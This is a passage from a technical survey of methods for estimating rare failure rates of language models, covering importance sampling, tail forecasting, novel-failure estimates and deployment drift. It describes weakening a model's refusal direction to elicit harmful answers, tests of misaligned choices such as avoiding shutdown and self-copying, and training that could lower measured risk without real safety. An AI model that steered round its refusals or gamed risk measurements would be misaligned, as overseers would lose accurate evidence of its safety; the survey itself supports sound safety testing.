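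|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 date errors only | 95% | 1 | 50 |
| About 50 date errors and one currency error | 5% | 21 | 1.1 |

The estimate is still right on average, but any single estimate is either half the true rate or ten times too high. The average weight w̄ has risen from 0.002 to 1, so the method no longer reduces the number of samples needed.

The last column is a common diagnostic, the effective sample size of the weighted failures:

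(Σw)² / Σw²

If all the weights are equal, this is the number of failures. If one weight dominates, it is close to 1, and the tester can see that the estimate rests on a single case. But the formula covers only the failures that the test found. In the more likely result it gives 50, which looks reassuring, although the test has missed half of the problem.

An upper bound reflects the uncertainty better here. The tester has seen no failures in about 5,000 of the other conversations, so by the rule of three the failure rate among the other conversations could be as high as 6 in 10,000. That is 60 times the estimate of p. As with stratified sampling, a precise estimate doesn't guarantee a tight upper bound.

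Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, encountered this problem with Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, which they had fine-tuned to write secure code. To make insecure code more common, they shifted the model's token probabilities in the opposite direction to the fine-tuning. They then judged 1,024 answers from this amplified model and reweighted the failures. For one function, direct sampling had found 21 failures, a rate of 12 per 100,000, but none of those failing programs appeared among the amplified model's failures. The reweighted estimate was 1.3% of the direct rate, with a 95% interval of only 0.8% to 2% of that rate. For another function, the estimate was 11 times too high because one rare failure received most of the weight.

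Reweighting was accurate to within a factor of 1.4 when the amplified failures covered at least 90% of the direct ones. But a tester can measure this coverage only by collecting direct failures, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

Reichherzer and colleagues therefore prefer a different estimate from the same answers. They use the token probabilities of the failures to calculate how quickly the failure rate rises with amplification, then extrapolate back to the original model. Across 41 tests, with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000, 37 of these estimates were within a factor of three of the direct ones. The method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes almost linearly with amplification, and its estimates for two functions were wrong by factors of about eight and five.

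### Rare inputs to small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, brought the problem to language models and called it low-probability estimation. They studied rare inputs to models that always chose the most likely next token, so a given prompt either always produced the target token or never did. The three models were small transformers with one, two and four layers. The prompts were artificial, such as hexadecimal strings or English words in random order. The researchers drew each token independently, so they could calculate each prompt's probability, P(x), exactly.

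For each model and each of eight kinds of prompt, Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random prompts to find each output token's true rate. They then picked 256 target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. One treats each position in the prompt separately. It uses gradients to work out how much each possible token would raise the model's score for the target, and draws the helpful tokens more often. The other draws whole prompts from

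V(x) ∝ P(x) e^(M(x)/T)

where M(x) is the model's score for the target token and T sets how strongly the sampling favours high scores. It does this by a random walk that changes one token at a time. This can find combinations that matter only together, for example when the target becomes likely only if the last two tokens match.

The other two methods used what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, which doesn't need any failing prompts. The better one records the model's internal activations just before the output on n random prompts and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives n² artificial activations, or 4.3 billion from 65,536 prompts. The estimate is the proportion of these that would produce the target. This is valid if the two parts are independent. However, uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other,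 and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this dependence can bias the estimate.

Importance sampling was the most accurate method overall. Its position-by-position version did better on the smaller models, and its random-walk version did better on the larger ones. The simplest extrapolation method, which fits a bell curve, barely improved on guessing the same constant for every token. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because some failing inputs are practically impossible to find. For example, if a model computed SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but it would be easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random.

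The comparison has some weaknesses. An event with a rate of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so the lowest true rates are uncertain. Many of the raw estimates were also zero, so to score them, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known rates of other tokens. Somebody testing for a real rare failure wouldn't have those known rates.

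### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

A harmful answer is usually long, and the model may give one only occasionally to the same question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the per-prompt failure probability q, which is the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed question. They draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, have a judge label them, and weight the harmful ones by how likely the original model would be to write them.

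To build the unsafe version, researchers compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusal, and partly removing that direction makes the model more willing to help. Removing too much of it makes the answers so different from the original model's that their weights become unstable. An answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, so small differences multiply. If the unsafe version makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely.

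Angell and colleagues limit this effect by mixing the two models' probabilities at each token. They can also let the unsafe version write only the start of an answer and have the original model finish it, so tokens after the switch have a ratio of 1. They choose the strength of the steering, the mixture and the switching point by searching on 10% of the questions.

Angell and colleagues tested five open models with between 1 billion and about 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful questions from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling gave estimates similar to those from the 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report estimating rates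 near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

At those rates, the reference values are imprecise. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 appears on average once in 10,000 answers, and the 95% interval after a single failure runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also excludes questions with no harmful answers in the reference sample, so about 56 of the 313 questions remain for Olmo 3 7B. Among questions with the rarest failures, only those where a failure happened to appear are kept, so their reference rates tend to be too high.

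Some estimates are far too small to check. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, while a rewording of the same question gave 1.5 in 1,000. The first figure could be right, or the unsafe version may have missed the harmful answers Phi-4 actually gives. Ordinary sampling confirmed that wording matters a great deal. With 100 answers per question, Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to 5% of the original questions but 31% of the worst rewordings, so a precise estimate for one wording can be a poor guide to other wordings of the same request.

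Reweighting doesn't correct judging errors, so outputs wrongly flagged as failures inflate the estimate as much as they do in ordinary testing. But 500 samples produce few enough flags for people to review them all.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the model's weights to make the failure more common, instead of steering its activations. A penalty keeps the new model close to the original, and training adjusts the penalty's strength according to the effective sample size of the importance weights. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using more than 300 artificial events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For the easiest events to verify, with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain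 sampling, counting the compute used for training.

The individual estimates were still rough. When each estimate used 128 samples on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. That may be accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two similar versions of a service.

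### Learning which inputs cause failures

The cross-entropy method learns V from the failures it finds. Engineers have used it to estimate failure rates for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). It starts with a family of possible distributions and looks for the one closest to the ideal V. If each input is a list of separate choices, the update is simple. The new probability of a value is

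total weight of failures with that value / total weight of all failures

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* applies this to rare inputs, using the maths templates from the first section. One template asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. About 82% of the failures of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on this template had the fraction 2/7, which uniform sampling from the 31 possible fractions would choose 3% of the time. The method moves a tenth of the way to the new distribution in each round. If the first round's failures followed the same pattern, the probability of drawing 2/7 would rise to about 11%.

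After ten rounds, the researchers mix the learned distribution with the original one, a technique statisticians call defensive sampling. If 10% of the draws come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10, and failures missed in those rounds can still turn up. If n draws produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is 30/n, which is loose but still usable.

The three models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, answered each problem several times, and only a wrong majority vote counted as a failure. With the largest number of votes and 10% defensive sampling, the method reduced the number of problems needed by a factor of between 1 and 156, with a median of about 4.6. The largest reduction was for Gemini on a template about harvesting fruit, where the reduction was negligible with four votes, about threefold with eight and 156-fold with 16.

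The formula for w̄ helps explain that jump. If a tester draws each input in proportion to its share of failures, as the method aims to do, the average weight w̄ equals the share of use on which the model can fail at all. This share is p, the ideal value, for a pure rare-input model and 1 for a pure rare-output model, where the method saves no samples. Voting removes most of the occasional errors and leaves the problems that the model consistently gets wrong. When q varies between inputs without being 0 or 1, it is better to draw each input in proportion to P(x)√q(x).

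The savings therefore apply to a service that takes a vote before it answers, but may not apply to one that gives each user a single random answer.

The paper's title refers to 99.999% reliability, or one failure per 100,000, but the lowest nonzero failure rate it measured was 17 per 100,000. Some pairs of model and template had no failures, and the paper gives them a 99% interval of zero to 0.5 per 100,000. To get enough data for the comparison, the researchers stored 16 to 40 answers to each of about 100,000 problems per template, then resampled them up to a billion times. Resampling can't reveal a failure that is missing from the stored answers, so the upper limit of 0.5 per 100,000 is probably too low.

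The cross-entropy method also needs some failures to start from. If a round produces none, the distribution doesn't change. At a failure rate of one in a million, ten rounds of 100,000 problems would produce about one failure. The 2020 survey describes finding the first failures as a major difficulty in other fields too.

### Moving towards extreme answers

Some rare outputs have a score that shows how close an ordinary answer came. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use such scores with methods from statistical physics. For a fixed prompt, let φ(y) be the score of answer y. They sample from a tilted distribution

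V(y) ∝ P(y) e^(−λφ(y))

where λ controls how strongly the sampling favours low scores, or high ones if λ is negative. To do this, they start with one answer, cut it at a random point and let the model rewrite the rest. They accept the new answer with probability

min(1, e^(−λ(φ_new − φ_old)))

and otherwise keep the old one. If λ = −1, for example, they always accept a higher score but accept a drop of 2 only 14% of the time. The model's own probabilities cancel out, so the tester needs only its text. A further calculation combines the samples from many values of λ and recovers how often each score would occur in ordinary use.

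Dorman and colleagues tried this on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, using one main prompt about a rhinoceros. They measured how often its stories were very hard to read and how often the model assigned them unusually high or low probability. The baseline was 4.2 million ordinary stories. The tilted sampling reached extreme scores that the baseline never produced, with about the same number of generated tokens (some 400 million). Many of the hardest stories to read were one syllable repeated over and over.

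The researchers had no ordinary samples against which to check the most extreme estimates, so they compared results from half of each run with those from the full run. Some tail estimates changed by almost as much as their own value, so the researchers consider them likely to be correct only to an order of magnitude. At the price used earlier, $2.50 per million tokens, 400 million tokens for a single prompt would cost $1,000.

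The method also struggles when the outcome is simply yes or no. If the failure is an agent deleting a database, for example, there is no score to follow until it happens, and Dorman and colleagues say that users would have to construct a smoother substitute. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it found no cases of events rarer than about one in 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes another method that samples only from the original model. It repeatedly shifts effort towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the failure.

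### Closed models and natural traffic

The methods need very different kinds of access:

| Method | Targets | Lowest rates with a direct check | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Rare inputs | One in a billion, for single tokens | Weights and exact input probabilities |
| Angell and colleagues | Rare outputs | About one in 10,000 | Weights, and examples of safe and unsafe behaviour |
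| *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* | Rare inputs | 17 in 100,000 | Answers, and a list of input choices with known probabilities |
| Dorman and colleagues | Rare outputs | Roughly one in a million | Answers that the model can continue from any point, and a graded score |
| Yang and colleagues | Rare outputs | One in a billion, for artificial events | Weights, and a smooth training signal |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Rare outputs | A few in 100,000 | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning |

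Developers have all of this access to their own models, but outsiders usually get only text from closed models. Of these methods, only the cross-entropy method has results on a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Dorman and colleagues' method could work through an ordinary interface if the service lets users write the start of an answer for the model to continue.

None of these experiments used natural traffic. Angell and colleagues also tested for flattery and invented facts, but they used leading questions because typical prompts almost never cause these failures. They name ordinary use as a goal for future work. *SCARCE* (2026) comes closer to natural traffic by estimating how often a population of users would get a policy-breaking answer when a chosen fraction of them are attackers, though the population is modeled rather than sampled from real users.

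Differences between prompts also limit how many samples an output method can save on prompts from the logs, even if it gives the exact q for each one. Compared with one ordinary answer per prompt, the number of samples could fall by at most a factor of 1/r, where r is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. For the values of r estimated earlier for Gemma 3n E4B, that maximum would be between 1.4 and 3.3. Angell and colleagues found 10- to 20-fold savings, but for one question at a time.

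A provider with logs can also favour risky prompts without needing a formula for P(x). It can select logged prompts by a classifier's score, as in the content-moderation methods described earlier, and weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the 1% of prompts with the highest scores cause 90% of the failures, dividing the test optimally between these prompts and the rest would reduce the number of samples needed about sixfold. If they cause 99%, the reduction would be about 25-fold.

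## Can failure rates be extrapolated beyond what was tested?

A tester can extrapolate from prompts that came close to failing, instead of using importance sampling to make rare failures appear in a test. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer. A deployment with a million prompts will probably contain riskier ones, and the tester may be able to estimate how much riskier from the highest risks in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a forecasting method.

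### Extreme value theory

The average of many independent measurements tends to follow a bell curve, almost whatever the distribution of the individual measurements. Extreme value theory gives a similar result for the highest of many measurements. Under fairly general conditions, its distribution approaches one of three types:

- Gumbel, if the chance of exceeding a value falls roughly exponentially as the value rises
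- Fréchet, if that chance falls more slowly, so that some values lie far above the rest
- Weibull, if the values have a hard upper limit

Hydrologists use the theory to estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a century of records.

Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, partly by analogy with training. A language model's prediction error falls as a power law of the computing power used to train it. Training and trying more prompts are both kinds of search, so the logarithm of the highest risk might follow a power law too. They offer this analogy as intuition and rely on experiments for support.

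### One forecast, step by step

Jones and colleagues call a prompt's per-prompt failure probability, q, its elicitation probability. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate q for each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each q to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores. About i/m of all prompts should score at least as high as the i-th highest.
4. Fit a straight line through these ten points, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
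5. For a deployment of n prompts, find the score that one prompt in n exceeds, which is −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

In an invented example, a line fitted to a test of 1,000 prompts has one prompt in 100 with a q of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 with a q of at least 0.001. Then a is −8.0 and b is −22.4. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest q by 3/4. The base-10 logarithm therefore goes from −4 at 100 prompts to −3 at 1,000, −2.25 at 10,000 and −1.69 at 100,000.

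| Prompts in deployment | Forecast q of the worst prompt | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 7% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | 54% |
| 1 million | 5.4% | over 99.9% |

The second column shows the paper's worst-query risk, the highest q among the n prompts. The third column shows its aggregate risk, the chance that at least one prompt leads to a failure when each gets one answer. This equals 1 minus the n-demand reliability. Another measure, behaviour frequency, is the share of prompts whose q exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, one prompt in 6.6 million leads to a failure more than 10% of the time.

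The aggregate risks in the table assume that the line holds for all prompts, which gives a failure probability p of about 8 in a million. Jones and colleagues instead use the observed values of q for common prompts and the line only for rarer ones. In the example, about 60% of p comes from prompts at least as common as one in 1,000, which the test covers. Extrapolation therefore matters much more for the worst prompt than for p.

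### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the experiments used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each question, and the researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, or up to 500,000 for aggregate risk. To avoid repeated sampling, they usually calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, or a keyword within it.

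A second set of experiments gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Choosing the misaligned answer counted as a failure.

The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The paper gives the average errors in powers of ten, and the table converts them into factors.

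| Forecast | Tail fit off by a factor of | Bell curve off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

The tail fit clearly beat the baseline, but some forecasts were extremely wrong. For dangerous information, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Given the average error, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so in absolute terms the average error was still below two percentage points. The typical error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test prompts to about 22 with 1,000.

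The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of any harmful answer, so in a smaller experiment Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each answer contained the keyword. Their forecasts of the highest q among up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for reusing the highest q in the test. In cases where a deployment prompt had a q above 50% but no test prompt did, the forecast was above 50% three quarters of the time.

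However, repeated sampling cancels much of the method's saving in model answers. Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 answers, which is enough to test 100,000 different prompts once each and measure p without extrapolation.

Importance sampling could reduce the compute needed to estimate q. Angell and colleagues used it on 7,725 rewordings of harmful questions, with a random 30% as the test set and the other 70% as the deployment set. They predicted the highest q in the deployment set quite accurately from the test set. But this was an easy test of extrapolation, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and, with 25 rewordings of each question, nearly every question appeared in both.

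### A group that the test missed

The forecast assumes that unseen prompts continue the pattern of the seen ones. Suppose that, in the worked example, one prompt in 20,000 also contains text pasted from a corrupted file, and that the model fails half the time on each of these prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the ten highest scores lie on the same line as before, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts is still a worst q of 2.1%. But a deployment of that size has a 99% chance of containing at least one corrupted prompt, with a q of 50%. The true p is about 33 in a million, four times the value calculated from the line.

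The problem can't be detected from the fitted data or from a confidence interval around the line, because the interval describes only the noise in the common group. By the rule of three, a group that is absent from 1,000 random test prompts could still make up as much as 3 in 1,000 prompts in use, and the scores on the other prompts put no limit on how often it fails. Ruling out a group as common as 1 in 20,000 takes 60,000 random prompts with none from that group.

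Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a similar problem with real prompts. They used WildChat messages marked as toxic and counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a deployment of only 2,050 prompts.

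These errors go against the method's usual bias. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast tends to be too high even when the tail is perfectly straight. If the deployment is 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 4.6 times larger than that. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues, whose worst-query forecasts for dangerous information were too low only 34% of the time. The WildChat results may differ because WildChat's prompts came from many people with different purposes, whereas one model following a single set of instructions wrote all the prompts for each dangerous question. The two studies also used different models and definitions of failure, so this explanation is uncertain.

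Fitting a more flexible curve can correct for a tail that bends, but it adds no information about a group missing from the sample. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the language model to make its risks easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 3.2 for a small Qwen model. They warn that such training could lower the measured risk without making the model safer.

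The shape of the tail is hard to estimate even for prompts the tester has seen. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of open models' answers. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to make its tail much heavier, raising the shape parameter by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009, although the smaller sample had passed a standard test of fit. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two tails' shape parameters takes about 1,570 extreme values from each. Jones and colleagues assume the shape instead, but their ten scores are far too few to check that assumption. Zhou's results give it some indirect support, because the tails looked close to Gumbel once he converted the scores to an unbounded scale.

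Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to the particular test set, have no uncertainty estimates and don't account for changes in the kinds of prompts a model receives. They hope that, for many risks, past queries represent future ones, so that developers can build tests from logs or a small beta release. Such tests would contain each kind of prompt in the right proportion, but a sample of 1,000 prompts from the logs would still have a 95% chance of missing the corrupted files.

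They also suggest forecasting during deployment, by tracking the highest q so far and refitting the line as evidence accumulates. This handles the two-group problem better. The first 100,000 live prompts would include about five with corrupted text, and a provider that estimated q for every prompt would notice them. By then, users would already have seen two or three failures, which may be tolerable if the failures are wrong answers but not if they are catastrophic.

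### The chance of a new kind of failure

Extrapolating q requires a definition of the failure in advance. OpenAI's audit for unlisted failures, described earlier, had to assume that there would be at most ten new kinds. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, doesn't need to assume a number. If f₁ kinds of failure have occurred exactly once in n demands, then

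P(the next demand shows a new kind of failure) ≈ f₁/n

To see why, we can set aside any one of the n demands and treat it as the next one. It shows a kind of failure that did not occur in the others only if that kind occurred exactly once among the n demands, which is true of f₁ of them.

Suppose 10,000 test conversations contain 60 failures of 20 kinds, and eight of the kinds occurred only once. The next conversation has about an 8 in 10,000 chance of showing a new kind of failure. The next failure has about an 8 in 60 (13%) chance of being a new kind.

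Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. He counted the distinct paths that inputs took through the image library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred once and the chance had fallen to 8 in 10 million. No input had caused a crash. A first crash would also count as new behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour in general, which is why Böhme calls the estimate the residual risk.

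For crashes alone, the rule of three would give a much lower figure, 2.4 in 100 million, but it assumes that the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. That assumption fails here because the fuzzer uses its discoveries to choose later inputs. Böhme's experiments on six programs suggest that the Good–Turing estimate still works reasonably well in this situation. The Good–Turing estimate also measures how much of the program's behaviour remains untested, which a count of crashes can't show.

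The estimate covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore interprets residual risk as the chance that an attacker with no more resources and no more efficient a fuzzer than the tester finds a flaw the tester missed. A more capable attacker could have a much better chance.

### What the estimate needs for language models

A tester can apply the same idea to kinds of prompt, much as Böhme did to paths. If 1,000 test prompts fall into 200 topics and 30 of those topics appear only once, about 3% of use concerns topics that the test missed. This estimate gives the tester some warning of missing topics before extrapolating. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends it to situations tested too few times to give a reliable result.

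For kinds of failure, the first difficulty is precision. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee that holds for any distribution. At 95% confidence, the Good–Turing estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 √(ln 80 / n)

of the true probability. For the 10,000 conversations, that margin is 5 percentage points, around an estimate of 0.08%. A simple upper bound on all failures, 0.74% after 60 failures, is tighter, and it also covers new kinds. Reducing the guaranteed margin to one in a million would take about 26 trillion demands.

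*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a tighter bound that remains valid even if the developer checks it after every trial and stops when the bound is low enough. The method works like a bet that the chance of a new kind of failure is below a limit u. In the simplest version, the stake starts at 1. Each trial without a new kind of failure multiplies the stake by 1 + u, and each trial with one multiplies it by u. If the true chance is at least u, the stake doesn't grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If it reaches 20, the developer can stop testing.

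For a limit of one in a million, this takes 3 million trials in a row without a new kind of failure, the same number the rule of three gives. A single new kind of failure would add about 14 million trials. The full method requires fewer extra trials because it averages over smaller bets and later starting points.

Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an automated judge's descriptions of failures formed 538 categories. It took about 3,045 sessions on average to reduce the bound on the chance of a new kind of failure to 10% per session. At most about a fifth of the sessions contained any failure, so about half of the failures in later sessions could still have been new kinds. The experiment also drew repeatedly from the same sessions, so it couldn't produce any kind of failure outside the 538, though real use probably has more.

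All 3,045 of those sessions needed accurate labels. A version that used a cheap judge and checked a random sample of its labels needed only 896 accurate labels, but 8,943 sessions. Judging errors are a particular problem here because false flags may have little in common. If a judge wrongly flags ten of 10,000 conversations and each looks like a separate kind of failure, f₁ rises from 8 to 18.

The method also requires trials that represent real use, or known weights to correct for the difference. It also needs a rule for deciding when a failure is new. A fuzzer can decide this automatically from the path an input takes through the code. With a language model, the tester could count all invented citations as one kind of failure or divide them by subject, and the finer division would usually give a higher f₁. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes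 wouldn't prevent it. This is useful in practice, but the estimate then depends on how well the fixes work, and it doesn't show how serious the next new failure will be.

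## How long does a bound stay valid after deployment?

An upper bound from testing applies only to the service version, operational profile and judge used in the test. All three can change after release, sometimes without anyone noticing. Bounds on rare failures are especially easy to invalidate, because a change too small to affect a benchmark score can make a very rare failure many times more frequent.

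### Four sources of change

Write Pₜ for the operational profile at time t, qₜ for the per-prompt failure probability, and sₜ and fₜ for the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate. The rate of flags is then

Σₓ Pₜ(x) [sₜ qₜ(x) + fₜ (1 − qₜ(x))]

New users and new tasks change Pₜ. A new model, an edited system prompt or a faulty server changes qₜ, and a new judge or rubric changes sₜ and fₜ. People who adapt to a service's defences can change several of these terms at once by looking for inputs that make the model fail and failures that the judge will miss.

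A rise in flags could come from any of these, and Zhao argues that assessors need to tell them apart because each undermines a different part of the evidence. A provider can check whether the judge has changed by running it on stored outputs with known labels, and whether the service has changed by sending it stored prompts and scoring the responses with the same judge. If neither explains the extra flags, the users or their tasks have probably changed. When only one conversation in 100,000 fails, the stored prompts should include many that have failed before, because 10,000 random ones would rarely reveal a change.

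### How a small shift breaks a bound

Suppose that a service fails once in a million conversations, and that 1% of its traffic then moves to a kind of task on which it fails once in 100 times. The new failure rate is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or one in 10,000. That is a hundredfold rise, although overall accuracy has fallen by only 0.01 percentage points.

Two general bounds limit the damage from a distribution shift, provided the service itself stays the same. One uses the total variation distance, δ = ½ Σ |P_new(x) − P_old(x)|, which is the fraction of traffic that has moved. Since q can't exceed 1,

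p_new ≤ p_old + δ

This bound covers the case where every conversation that moved now fails, so in the example it guarantees only that the new rate is below about 1%, or 10,000 times the old one. It would guarantee that a rate of one in a million at most doubles only if δ were below one in a million. Nobody can measure a shift that small directly in open-ended text, because most long prompts occur only once.

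The other bound uses the density ratio. If no input has become more than M times as common as before, then

p_new ≤ M × p_old

The table compares the two bounds, with all rates per 100,000 conversations. The refunds row is the bank assistant from the first section.

| Change in use | Old rate | New rate | Total-variation bound | Density-ratio bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of traffic moves to a task that nobody brought before | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
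| Refunds grow from 0.1% to 5% of use | 2 | 51 | 4,900 | 100 |
| Half of use grows by 20% and the rest shrinks by 20% | 2 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 10,000 | 2.4 |

The density-ratio bound works well when the shift in use is broad but mild, while the total-variation bound is too loose to be useful. If users bring a new kind of task, however, the density ratio is infinite and its bound gives no limit. A provider can combine the two bounds by setting aside all demands that are new or whose share of use has grown by more than a factor of M. If these demands make up a share ε of current use, the new failure rate is at most M × p_old + ε. To show that ε is below one in a million, the provider needs a reliable way to recognise such demands and a sample of 3 million current conversations that contains none of them.

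A provider can also reweight its old test results, multiplying each result by P_new(x)/P_old(x). This is importance sampling with the old profile as the test distribution, and it works if the old tests covered every kind of demand and no weight is very large. Zhao warns that weighting can't replace observations from regions that the test left out. Suppose the bank's assistant passed 300,000 random conversations without a failure, for a bound of 1 per 100,000. Only about 300 of them were refunds, so the failure rate on refunds could still be 1%. If refunds grow to 5% of use, they alone could add 50 failures per 100,000 conversations, and reweighting the same 300 refunds can't rule that out. Another 30,000 refund conversations without a failure would cut that figure to 0.5 per 100,000.

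Reweighting whole categories also relies on the conversations within each category staying similar. If the new refund customers ask harder questions than the old ones did, the reweighted estimate will be too low.

### How much do deployed services change?

OpenAI's data show that failure rates can change considerably under the same model name. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates varied within the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with how much rates changed from each release to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent releases, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between releases were larger.

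This doesn't show that users' habits matter more than model updates, because part of the weekly variation came from the service. OpenAI changed system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments. Chance probably contributed too. The GPT-5 sample averages about 15,000 conversations a week, so a category with 10 flags per 100,000 would produce one or two flags a week. Its measured rate could easily double or halve without any change in the true rate. Williams and colleagues do list reasons to expect changes in use, including world events, new third-party tools and the time of year.

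Faults in the serving system can make a model fail more often even when its weights don't change. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained of worse answers. *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (InfoQ, 2025) reports that the company's postmortem traced the problem to three bugs. One bug affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September and became more common from 29 August, according to a status notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that the bugs affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Worse answers aren't necessarily more dangerous, but if a fault affecting 16% of requests made serious failures 100 times as frequent on those requests,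 the overall rate would rise about 17-fold.

Deliberate changes outside the model can have similar effects. In spring 2026, three changes to Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, made its answers worse but did not affect the interface for outside developers. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March, introduced a bug on 26 March that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added a line to the system prompt on 16 April that limited the length of answers. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and staff use. The prompt change passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like vague, inconsistent degradation.

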